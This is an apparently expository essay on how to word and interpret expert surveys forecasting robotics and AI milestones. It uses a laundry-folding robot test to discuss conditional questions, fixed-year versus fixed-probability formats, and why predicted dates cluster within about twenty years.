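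No catastrophe has halted progress since 2012, so under the first version of the condition Rohrer's forecast still stands and people can check it in 2032. But there have been wars every year, so on a literal reading of the note the condition failed almost at once and nobody can score the forecast. Rohrer's reply doesn't show which version he used, and he called his answers "wild-ass guesses", so he may not have weighed either closely. Anyone who quotes him as predicting human-level AI by 2052 should at least mention that he was assuming things would go well.

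People asked to assume the same conditions can still give very different dates. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was asked the same question and answered 20, 100 and 200 years. His 50% year is about sixty years later than Rohrer's.

### If it happens at all

Some questions ask respondents whether an event will happen and then ask them to date it on the assumption that it does, a condition that is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute asked such a question in the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, if it happens. The definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so the answers are not forecasts about robots, but the arithmetic is the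 same for a robotics milestone.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Together these imply a chance of roughly 40% (0.80 × 0.50) by 2050. The experts also gave conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become 20% and 60% overall. The overall forecast therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, perhaps around 2057. The Institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below it.

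The 40% is only an illustration, because multiplying two group medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the experts' overall chances. In an invented example, three experts give chances of 100%, 80% and 30% that the event will ever happen. In the same order, they give chances of 50%, 90% and 20% that it will happen by 2050 if it happens at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances by 2050 are 50%, 72% and 6%, and the median of those is 50%. The organisers can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

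The condition "if it happens" hardly matters for laundry, since almost everyone expects a robot to manage it eventually, but it matters more for "most manual work". A respondent who gives that milestone only a 40% chance of ever happening has no year by which she thinks it is 50% likely, yet she can still answer "2060" when a survey asks for the year if it happens. If her answer were published without the condition, readers would wrongly conclude that she expects the milestone to happen.

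### Delays that money shortens only in part

Even if a question assumes generous funding, some milestones can't be reached by next year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines a case in which robots suddenly become useful enough to create enormous demand and manufacturers can raise almost any amount of capital. Even with unlimited money, building a new factory takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American companies could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

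Component production also takes time to expand. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's current output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry used any. Manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so there is room to grow, but far less than putting robots in most homes would require.

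If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible and anything above 15 million unlikely without unusual luck. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. There was a similar delay in the Second World War, when the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite the urgency and massive government spending.

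More money might allow three to five times as many robots to be built, but buyers would still have to wait. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers' existing plans to support 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and they think a demand shock could raise that to 5–15 million. If a country wanted a humanoid in 50 million homes, factories making 10 million a year would need five years to supply them, even if nobody else bought any. A simpler machine with two arms and a table might avoid some of these limits.

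War can also speed up production. Drone makers supplying the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and grew to make more than two million drones a year. A condition such as "no wars" therefore excludes some of the futures in which hardware advances fastest, as well as those in which war destroys laboratories.

These delays affect deployment much more than feasibility. One laboratory robot needs a few dozen reducers, which a rich lab can buy. A respondent estimating when the first robot will pass the laundry test can therefore ignore factory construction, but one estimating when most households will own such a robot can't, regardless of the funding clause. The production forecasts are also conditional. They assume that capable robots arrive by the end of 2027 and that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion, without robots building more robots. Denain and Rivière don't predict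 that this will happen.

### Conditions for the laundry question

The test with ten homes and thirty garments contains a condition of its own. An independent tester has to organise it, and if nobody does, no robot can pass. Respondents also need to know whether the robot has to exist or whether it is enough that a leading lab could build one. For a plain prediction, the writer could add:

> Answer for the world as you expect it to be, allowing for the chance of war, recession or new laws, and the chance that nobody pays for the work. Give the first year in which a robot exists that would pass the test, even if nobody has held the test.

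A funder who wants to know what its money would achieve needs a different version:

> Suppose a foundation picks one robotics problem by lottery, and the lottery selects laundry. From January 2027, it gives a leading robotics lab $50 million a year for eight years, on top of whatever others spend. Everything else goes on as you expect. What is the chance that a robot able to pass the test exists by the end of 2034?

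The funder should also ask a random half of the respondents the same question without the lottery and the grant, to see how much respondents think the $400 million would add. The funder should replace this arbitrary amount with its real budget, since a respondent who expects $400 million to make a difference might expect $4 million to make none.

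## Choose between asking for a year, a probability or a share

After settling the laundry test and its assumptions, a survey writer still has to decide what to ask for. Respondents can give the year by which a robot has a 50% chance of passing, the probability that one passes by 2036, or the share of the time people now spend on laundry that robots could take over by 2036. The year and the probability should lead to the same forecast, but in ESPAI they don't. Although the share is also a percentage, it measures how much of the work robots could take over, not the chance that one passes the test.

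### Two formats, one curve

Respondents receive a probability and name a year in the fixed-probability format, while in the fixed-year format they receive a year and estimate a probability. If F(t) is a respondent's probability that the milestone happens within t years, a fixed-year answer might be F(10), and a fixed-probability answer might be the t at which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose a roboticist thinks that in any year when no robot can yet pass the laundry test, there is a 7% chance that one becomes able to. Her curve is then F(t) = 1 − 0.93^t, and her answers to ESPAI's usual questions would be:

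| Fixed-probability question | Her answer | Fixed-year question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1.5 | Chance within 10 years | 52% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 9.6 | Chance within 20 years | 77% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 31.7 | Chance within 50 years | 97% |

All six answers lie on the same curve, so neither format makes her more optimistic. Grace and colleagues call the formats "logically equivalent", except that they sample different points.

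The same holds for two random groups. If half of one group put their 90% year ten years away or sooner, the other group's median estimate of the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years should be about 90% or more.

### What the two halves of ESPAI answered

ESPAI's organisers assign each respondent to one format at random. AI Impacts published the 2016 medians for each half separately, including those for three physical tasks and three jobs:

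| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | 55%, 95%, 99% |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 5, 10, 20 | 30%, 70%, 95% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 57.5%, 85%, 99% |
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% |

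The half of respondents who named years gave a laundry-folding robot a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, while the half who gave probabilities put that chance at 55%. A newspaper could have reported either that experts were nearly sure of such a robot by 2026 or that they thought it only slightly more likely than not. Both halves gave the robot at least a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years.

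The race shows a similar gap, with a 50% chance within ten years in one format and 30% in the other. For surgeons the gap is larger, with 90% against 50% within fifty years. LEGO doesn't fit the pattern. The fixed-year half were slightly more optimistic at ten years (57.5% against 50%) and slightly less optimistic at twenty.

In 2016, only 30 respondents dated laundry, 28 the race and 35 LEGO, counting both formats together, according to Grace and colleagues. Each median for these physical tasks therefore comes from about fifteen people, and replacing a few of them could have changed it a lot. The LEGO result and part of the laundry gap may be noise. The 2023 wave collected around 250 estimates per physical task, or about 125 in each format. Grace and colleagues don't report those tasks by format, but anyone could make the comparison from the anonymised answers, and it would be far more reliable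 than the 2016 one.

The evidence is stronger for machines that outperform people at every task, because many more people answered. In 2016 the fixed-probability half put a 50% chance at 40 years, while the fixed-year half gave a 30% chance within 40 years. The organisers could compare the halves at exactly the same point only because they typed 40 years by mistake, instead of the 50 they used for the other milestones. They kept 40 years in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire so that the waves would match.

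AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also reports this difference for 2022. In 2023, 875 people answered this question in the fixed-probability format and 837 in the fixed-year format. Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability group and after 34 years in the fixed-year group. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, mixes the two. The fixed-probability answers alone would have given roughly 2040, and the fixed-year answers alone roughly 2057.

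Researchers also found the effect in people who don't work on AI. Grace (2017) says in *Some survey results!* that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, showed it on most of the same questions before the survey went out.

### Why people give later dates when they fill in probabilities

None of the ESPAI papers explains the difference, but the wording of the questions suggests some possible reasons. "How many years until" assumes that the milestone will happen, and anyone who doubts it has to type "never" into a box meant for a number. Respondents asked for probabilities at fixed years can express the same doubt by writing 60% for the fifty-year horizon. The fixed-year format also shows everyone the numbers 10, 20 and 50, which may suggest that the milestone is decades away. For laundry in 2016, half of the people who chose their own years put even odds at 5.5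 years or less, sooner than any year shown to the fixed-year group.

People may also dislike giving extreme probabilities. Someone who would name ten years as the "high chance" date may hesitate to write 90% next to "10 years", because the number feels like a stronger commitment. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the survey, but they could test the one about horizons by showing some respondents 3, 6 and 12 years instead of 10, 20 and 50 and comparing the curves.

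Each format also produces its own mistakes. In 2023 about 200 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 50% chance within ten years and 30% within twenty. The probability cannot fall, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. Some of them may have read the horizons as separate periods (the first ten years, the next ten and so on) and divided 100% among them. The organisers removed answers that looked like this. In the fixed-probability format, some people wrote "2033" instead of "10" for the number of years, and the organisers converted those answers. Wording the question as "at any time before the end of 2036" avoids both problems.

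Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, and averaged the results from the two formats. Averaging is a reasonable way to settle on a single date, but it hides how much the date depends on the format, so a report should print both results alongside the average.

The choice often depends on what the reader has to decide. A laundry company signing a ten-year lease needs to know the chance that robots can do the work before the lease ends, which is a fixed-year question. Someone with no date in mind, or who suspects the milestone is either two years away or sixty, learns more from a fixed-probability question, because three fixed years might all fall where the probability barely changes.

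### All tasks against all occupations

The largest wording effect in ESPAI comes from describing what looks like the same achievement in two ways. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task, and others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation.

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Machines could be built to do the work of any occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers" |
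| Questions leading up to it in the same block | None about jobs | Four named jobs, then one the respondent expects to be among the last |
| No-disruption clause | Yes | No |
| 50% date, 2016 wave | 45 years away | 122 years away |
| 50% date, 2022 wave | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% date, 2023 wave | 2047 | 2116 |

Both versions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The second definition even refers to an occupation as "the task". If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks that make up any job, so automating all occupations should come no later than automating all tasks, but respondents put it about seventy years later.

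The organisers used both answer formats with both versions, so the format doesn't explain the gap. In 2016, according to Grace, the median respondent who named years put a 50% chance of all tasks at 40 years and of all occupations at 90. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within twenty years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. The two versions are also unlikely to have reached different kinds of people by chance, since the gap exceeded sixty years in all three waves.

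Some of the seventy-year gap may come from how the dates are calculated. Respondents in the fixed-year half never gave a probability for any date more than fifty years away. In 2016 their median chance of full automation within fifty years was 3%, so the date when a typical respondent's curve reaches 50% has to be extrapolated. The organisers' gamma curves always reach 100% eventually, even for a respondent who thinks some jobs will never be automated. A date such as 2116 therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The forecast for all occupations has also been less stable than the one for all tasks. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the forecast for all tasks moved by one year and then thirteen. But the fitting can't explain the whole gap, since the respondents who named years also gave very different dates, and their answers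 needed no extrapolation.

#### What asking about jobs first might do

Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then did the same for an existing job they expected to be among the last automated, and finally for all occupations. For the half of the 2016 respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, AI Impacts reports medians of 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons, 50 for AI researchers and 100 for the job people chose themselves. The median for all occupations was 90 years.

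The order probably matters a lot. A respondent who has just written "100 years" for one difficult job can hardly write "40 years" for all jobs on the next line. Respondents who dated all tasks didn't have to search for the hardest one, so they may have pictured ordinary tasks and forgotten the few that would take longest. If so, the later date comes from people who thought harder about the word "all", although thinking harder about obstacles doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

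#### What respondents might mean by a task

People may also use "task" and "job" differently. A task sounds like something short with a clear end, while a job includes deciding what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Grace warns that "math research" and "math researcher" would be different milestones for this reason, and that the second should come later.

ESPAI's questions about folding laundry and retail sales give a robotics example of the same contrast. In 2016, the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on machines folding laundry as well as a clothing store employee within 5.5 years, and on the automation of retail salespeople within 13.5 years. The difference is sensible because a salesperson also finds sizes, handles refunds and talks to customers, and the job question adds that the machine must be cheaper. But it makes sense only because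 folding is one task among many. A question about all tasks should already cover talking to customers and handling refunds.

The gap between answers about occupations and answers about tasks may arise because people imagine robots when asked about occupations and software when asked about tasks. If so, it measures how long respondents expect robot hands to lag behind AI. The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated give this explanation little support. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard occupational groups, and the largest were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Construction and repair work was not in the top five, and respondents thinking mainly about hands would presumably have named it more often. In 2016, respondents also gave a much later date for AI researcher, a desk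 job, than for truck driver. Still, some respondents may have had the physical parts of healthcare or laboratory science in mind.

#### What the design can separate

Every respondent who dated all occupations saw the word "occupation", answered questions about particular jobs first, and had no clause ruling out major disruption. Everyone who dated all tasks saw the word "task", answered no questions about particular jobs first, and had a clause ruling out major disruption. Together, these three differences move the date by about seventy years, but the survey can't show how much each contributes. Collecting more answers with the same two versions would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't separate the three effects.

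Researchers could find out by varying the three parts separately, which would take eight versions (two wordings, with or without the jobs first, with or without the clause). The 2023 wave had 1,714 usable answers about all tasks and 774 about all occupations. Dividing those respondents evenly would have put about 310 people in each version, enough to detect effects of this size.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had come towards human-level performance in that time. If progress were steady, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This is weak evidence for the shorter estimate, because most areas of AI could reach human level while shortcomings in the rest still prevented AI from doing many jobs.

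A question about "most manual work" has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Most manual tasks" and "most manual jobs" could easily produce dates decades apart, and listing jobs before the question could shift the dates again. Researchers with enough respondents can give each version to a random group. With a small sample, they should use the version closest to what their readers want to know, and print the exact wording and the preceding questions next to the result.

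### Asking for a share of the work

Household robots may take over chores gradually, in which case no single year marks their arrival. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues at Oxford and Ochanomizu University in Tokyo avoided this problem in *The future(s) of unpaid work* (PLOS ONE, 2023) by fixing the date and asking how much of the work machines could do by then. They surveyed 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan about 17 kinds of housework and care. On average, the experts thought 39% of the time people spend on a domestic task could be automated within ten years. The estimate was highest for grocery shopping, at 59%, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21%.

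The team used the Delphi method, in which experts first answer privately, then see a summary of the others' answers and may revise their own. This lets people correct a misreading or consider something they had missed. It can also pull answers towards the middle merely because people don't like to stand out, so close agreement after the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who never saw each other's answers.

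The British experts averaged 42% and the Japanese 36%. British men expected more automation than British women, while Japanese men expected less than Japanese women. The researchers link the Japanese men's low estimates to how unequally couples in Japan divide housework. A man who does little housework may have a poor idea of what it involves, or see little reason to automate it. This explanation is a plausible guess, because the 65 experts split by country and gender make groups of only about sixteen on average. The pattern does show that the choice of experts can matter as much as the wording of the question.

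A share of 39% is easy to misread as a 39% chance. Suppose laundry takes an hour, including 25 minutes of folding. One expert is certain that within ten years robots will do all the folding and nothing else, so she gives a share of 42%. Another thinks there is a 42% chance that a robot will do the whole hour's work and otherwise will do none of it, so the share he expects on average is also 42%. But if asked whether a robot will be able to fold laundry in ten years, she will say yes and he will say probably not.

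The share also depends on which hours count. An estimate for laundry could start from the time people now spend sorting, loading and folding, which excludes the washing machine's work, or from the time washing by hand took, most of which machines eliminated long ago. An average over 17 tasks may also differ from the share of a family's total hours, because families spend far more time on cooking than on some other chores. Even when 80% of a task can be automated, people may not gain any free time if the remaining 20% requires them to stay next to the robot.

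### A share of panellists

The LEAP survey asked panellists to estimate a different kind of share, the percentage of the panel that would later pick each of three scenarios as the closest match to the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios described the state of AI at the end of 2030 after slow, moderate or rapid progress. Each covered the abilities of household robots as well as advances in other fields, such as research and writing.

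This percentage is the share of the panel expected to pick the scenario, not the scenario's probability. Suppose a panellist sees a 40% chance that AI advances so quickly that 60% of the panel will pick "rapid", and expects only 10% to pick it otherwise. Her best estimate of the share is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%, although she gives a 40% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". A colleague who is certain that the panel will split 30%, 50% and 20% between rapid, moderate and slow also answers 30%, but he gives no chance that "rapid" will be the most popular choice.

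The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute first reported this as the chance that the scenario would happen. Critics pointed out that nobody had asked the panel for that chance. The institute then corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, which is a much weaker claim about the future.

Even after the correction, readers can learn almost nothing about robots from the answer. A panellist may expect excellent household robots by 2030 but disappointing progress in science. No scenario fits that view, so she has to decide which mismatch matters less. Another panellist may expect the reverse and pick the same scenario. To get a forecast for the robot, the institute would have to ask about it separately.

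### Three versions of the laundry question

After the description of the ten-home test, a writer could give one random half of the respondents this question:

> By the end of which year do you think there is a 10% chance that a robot able to pass the test exists? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? If you think the chance will never get that high, write "never".

The other half would get:

> What is the chance that a robot able to pass the test exists at any time before the end of 2029? Before the end of 2036? Before the end of 2046? Each answer should be at least as high as the one before it.

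An online survey could then draw a curve from each respondent's answers, restate a few points on it in the other format ("You seem to think there is a 70% chance by 2036") and let people adjust their answers. The organisers should also keep the first answers, because the size of the adjustment shows how firmly people held them.

A question about the share of the work needs a different description, because the test covers only folding:

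> Think of the time that households in your country spent on laundry in 2026, from collecting dirty clothes to putting clean ones away. What percentage of that time could a robot on sale in 2036 save them, after subtracting the time they would spend supervising it?

A respondent might answer 2033, 65% and 20% to the three questions (giving the year by which she sees a 50% chance, and the chance by 2036) without contradicting herself. She expects a robot to fold well within a few years, thinks it may cost too much to sell by 2036, and doubts that it will carry the basket upstairs.

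## Explain why the answers gather within about twenty years

An answer of 2033 for the laundry robot is not unusual. ESPAI's combined forecasts put three of the survey's four physical tasks within ten years, and the Boao panel's dates were no further off. But roboticists give much later dates for some broad milestones, and those milestones help to explain the near dates.

### Roboticists who said 2065

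Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked three groups when computers could match or beat a typical person in most human professions. The medians were:

| Group | People | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

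The robotics experts were Fellows of the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society and authors from ICRA, a leading robotics conference. The AI experts had published at the AAAI or IJCAI conferences, and the non-experts were readers of a news article about a poker program. The robotics experts put even odds 48 years ahead. The non-experts put them 22 years ahead, closer to "about twenty years" than any other group.

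Walsh calculated the median of 2065 by interpolating between 2050 and 2075, because respondents had to choose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Suppose 44% of a group choose 2050 or earlier and 54% choose 2075 or earlier. The 50% mark is six-tenths of the way from 44% to 54%, so the median is six-tenths of the way from 2050 to 2075, which is 2065. With numbers like these, one roboticist changing her answer would move the median by about two and a half years, so the four-year gap between the two expert groups means little. The 90% years for the experts are even rougher, because the list had no year after 2100 to interpolate towards.

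Three of the six years on the list were less than 25 years away, so the roboticists could easily have picked a near date. They had also just answered seven questions that asked them to sort 70 occupations by whether automation would threaten them "in the next two decades", and on average they put 29 at risk. If experts simply repeated the last time horizon they had read, their 50% year should have been near 2037.

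Walsh also describes a 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when we would achieve superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Superintelligence is a harder milestone than Walsh's, and neither is specifically about robots. Still, the two polls make it unlikely that experts habitually place everything twenty years away.

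### Two polls from 2026

In October 2026 the engineering company SoftServe published a poll of its own robotics team. According to 24 Канал's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя*, 85% of the engineers thought robots would need "at least 5–10 years" to become a normal part of everyday life. The figure combines 44% who said five to ten years and 41% who said more than ten.

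The 85% is the share who expect robots to take at least five years. It includes everyone who answered "more than ten years," so it isn't the share who expect them in five to ten years. Between 44% and 59% expect them within ten years, depending on how the other 15% answered. The phrase "at least 5–10 years" makes the 85% easy to misread, since a minimum should be one number.

24 Канал reports that the poll had 61 respondents and warns that it doesn't represent the industry. Finance.ua and Playtech's *Ce roboți ar putea ajunge în casele românilor în următorii cinci ani* both omit the size, but Playtech reports that 12%, 16%, 18% and 15% of respondents were at the four levels of seniority. Those numbers add up to 61, so they are almost certainly counts of people, not percentages. With 61 respondents, 44% is 27 engineers and 41% is 25.

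SoftServe's robotics director used the poll to argue that progress comes one task at a time, a message that suits a company that sells robotics engineering and builds robots for particular jobs. The articles also differ on which milestone the engineers were predicting. Playtech describes robots that can do varied household chores, while Finance.ua describes only robots becoming an ordinary part of life. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million service robots in 2025, so the milestone has arguably already passed by Finance.ua's looser description.

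The other poll comes from Cathay Innovation, a venture-capital firm with an interest in persuading people that robotics is a good investment. In May, the firm surveyed 135 investors, founders, operators and academics (Healy, 2026, *The Pragmatic Robotics Boom*). They expected mass adoption of industrial robots around 2030 and of consumer robots about five years later. Healy says the sample isn't representative and leans towards the US and Canada. About 40% of the investors gave the market's prospects the top score, against 59% of the other respondents. The firm still has an interest in the result, but the gap suggests that builders can be as keen as the people funding them.

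### Milestones that are neither done nor absurd

Dates for narrow tasks are near probably mainly because of how survey writers choose milestones. They don't ask when a robot will vacuum a floor, because robots already do, and few would ask when one will restore a cathedral by itself. That leaves mostly tasks that robots can now attempt but still do badly. Rivière and Denain, for example, chose tasks for their assessment partly by whether enough demonstrations existed. They were assessing current robots, not forecasting, but a survey that used their list would start with tasks on which robots had already made some progress.

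This selection can produce near dates in every survey even if every forecast is correct. Imagine 100 chores, of which robots will master one a year from 2027 to 2126. A survey writer in 2026 asks about the next twenty, and respondents who know the true dates put them about ten years away on average. In 2036 another writer drops the ten chores that robots have mastered, adds the next ten, and again gets correct dates that average about ten years away. A reader comparing the two surveys would think that roboticists always say ten years.

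Researchers could test whether the survey writers' choice of tasks causes the clustering by asking roboticists to date tasks drawn at random from diaries of what people did with their hands during one day. If the dates were scattered over a century, the choice of tasks would explain most of the clustering. If most still fell within twenty years, the cause would have to be something about the respondents or the format.

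### Horizons that come with the question

Around the turn of the century, 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute held a retreat near Pittsburgh. The organisers asked each of them to describe a useful robot that someone could build within five years. IT World Canada reports that one proposed a robot to inspect sewers, another a disposable aeroplane for checking on smoke in forests, and a third a RoboChef that would move around the kitchen and cook a meal. The organisers chose the five-year limit, so anyone who collected these proposals as forecasts would mistake that limit for agreement among the 40 roboticists.

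In the same article Hans Moravec, who had been building robots for 40 years, said that robots would reach human intelligence over the next 40 years. That milestone was much harder and was not part of the exercise, and his forecast went well past the exercise's horizon.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar effect on what gets into print. One of the questions behind the Cathay survey was "Will anything actually be folding our clothes before the decade is out?" A journalist can quote a yes as a prediction of a date before 2030, but a no doesn't supply a date, because the person might mean 2031 or 2070.

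It is less clear whether a horizon also shifts dates that people choose freely. Walsh's experts apparently weren't limited to dates within two decades, but they may be easier to sway on a task they have thought about less. An experiment could settle this for laundry. Before dating the ten-home test, a random half of the respondents would judge whether an unrelated robot will exist in five years, and the other half whether it will exist in fifty. If the first half then dated the laundry robot to 2031 and the second half to 2040, the horizon would account for the nine-year difference.

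### Round numbers and answer lists

Fontanka's *Робототехники обещают, что уже через 10 лет ребёнка можно будет оставить* (2021) quotes the head of a robotics laboratory at Innopolis University in Russia on the robots he expected in homes and offices. He predicted kitchen machines, guard robots and robots that watch over small children in ten years, and humanoids like those in films in twenty. Every date in the article is ten or twenty years away, though he presumably didn't expect kitchen machines and robot child-minders to arrive in exactly the same year.

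Rounding explains why answers cluster at ten and twenty years, but not why so few are longer. A person who expects a robot in 43 years will still round to 40 or 50. Researchers can measure the rounding by asking half the respondents for a number of years and half for a calendar year. In 2026, answers rounded to the nearest ten years will fall on dates like 2036 and 2046, while rounded calendar years will be dates like 2035 and 2040.

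Answer lists can distort the results more, because somebody has to decide what the last option means. The SoftServe engineers who ticked "more than ten years" might have meant 15 years or 60. Suppose the remaining 15% meant two to five years, and an analyst uses the middle of each range. If she counts "more than ten" as 15 years, the average answer is ten years. If she counts it as 40, the average is twenty. We therefore can't tell from the poll whether its answers gather within twenty years.

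### Grants, products and plans

Roboticists may also look only as far ahead as they plan their own work. A research grant often lasts three to five years, so someone who thinks two or three grants ahead is looking ten or fifteen years ahead. Product plans are usually shorter, and venture-capital funds commonly run for about ten years. This explanation is plausible but untested in the surveys described here. Organisers could test it by asking when each respondent's current grant or product plan ends and checking whether the predicted dates for laundry cluster shortly afterwards.

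A roboticist working on the milestone has another reason to give a near date, because she can list the remaining steps. Suppose she sees five stages of two years each and answers "ten years". If each stage has an 80% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all five finish on time is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Her estimate also leaves out any stage she hasn't thought of.

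Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind", which takes only work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. They argue that people estimate grind quite well, provided the project isn't their own, but that nobody is good at predicting when insights will come. Collecting another thousand hours of folding data is grind. Giving a cheap robot hand a sense of touch good enough to find the hem of a sheet may need an insight, which is hard to include in a project plan.

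If planning causes the near dates, researchers who work on folding cloth should predict an earlier date for the laundry robot than roboticists who work on drones or surgical arms. Walsh's data can't show whether they do, because his question was about "most human professions," and no one's research project is to automate most professions.

### Who agrees to give a date

Articles that collect experts' predicted dates leave out experts who don't give one. In April 2026, Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Robert Platt, a robotics researcher at Northeastern University, about robots that copy a task after watching a person do it. Platt called the work a "breakthrough" but hesitated to give any timeline for robots becoming common in homes.

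Survey answers will skew early if roboticists who expect the robot soon are more willing to reply. Suppose 40 of 100 roboticists expect a household robot within fifteen years and 60 expect it after 2060. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second reply to a survey, the organisers receive 24 near answers and 12 distant ones. Two-thirds of the replies then fall within fifteen years, although only 40% of the roboticists expect the robot that soon.

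Walsh gives some evidence that this happens with AI. In a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 64% of the delegates at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited, and the delegates typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Walsh's own robotics sample doesn't show whether roboticists behave the same way, because he kept sending out questionnaires until at least 100 people had replied, and the 101 replies don't show how many people declined. Organisers can check for the problem by following up a random sample of those who don't reply, perhaps with a payment and a single question.

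People who volunteer a date in public may differ even more from their colleagues. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements about human-level AI with surveys of similar people and finds that the survey dates are roughly a decade later. The comparison is rough, since about half the surveys gave later dates than the public statements would suggest and the other half roughly matched them.

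### Careers and lifetimes

A date about twenty years away can be convenient for a researcher, because the work seems relevant now but the prediction can't fail until late in the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. Of these, 34 (36%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead. No other range was as popular, but nearly two-thirds fell outside it.

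Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts were equally drawn to that range, with 21 of 62 predictions and 13 of 33. That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column which recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Rodney Brooks was on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted again with people sorted by field:

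| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The overall share is still 36%, but the range is now about 50% wider, so the clustering looks weaker than it did in 2012. AGI researchers chose this range twice as often as other AI researchers. That fits the career explanation, because their work seems pointless if AGI is a century away. It fits just as well if people who already expect AGI soon choose to work on it. Asking a random half of a group to sign their forecasts, while the other half stay anonymous, would help separate the two explanations, because people who sincerely expect AGI soon should give the same dates either way.

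Executives have a different incentive. A founder who is raising money needs a robot within a few years, not in twenty, so executives' predictions should cluster nearer the present than academics' do. A poll of both founders and professors could contain both clusters, and its median might fall between them.

Another theory is that people predict exciting technology will arrive just in time for them to see it, near the end of their lives. Armstrong and Sotala estimated life expectancy for the people behind 55 of the predictions and compared it with the predicted year. The two were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%). That share is hard to interpret on its own because some predictions would land that close by chance. AI Impacts used a cleaner test on a corrected version of the data. If people aimed for the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old should give a date about forty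 years later than a 70-year-old does. The correlation between age and years to AI was practically zero (−0.017).

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the theory may work better for technologies that could save the forecaster's life, such as copying a mind into a computer. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, reportedly found that pattern in public predictions of mind-copying, but nobody kept the data. A laundry robot wouldn't save the forecaster's life, so the theory is unlikely to explain why its predicted date is so near.

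### When "always ten years away" is correct

A forecaster with accurate beliefs can answer "ten more years" again and again, though most people would stop believing roboticists after hearing it for twenty years. The roboticist in the earlier example sees a 7% chance each year that a robot becomes able to pass the laundry test, as long as none can yet. She therefore puts the chance that no robot can pass it after t more years at 0.93^t, and until one can, her 50% year stays about ten years away.

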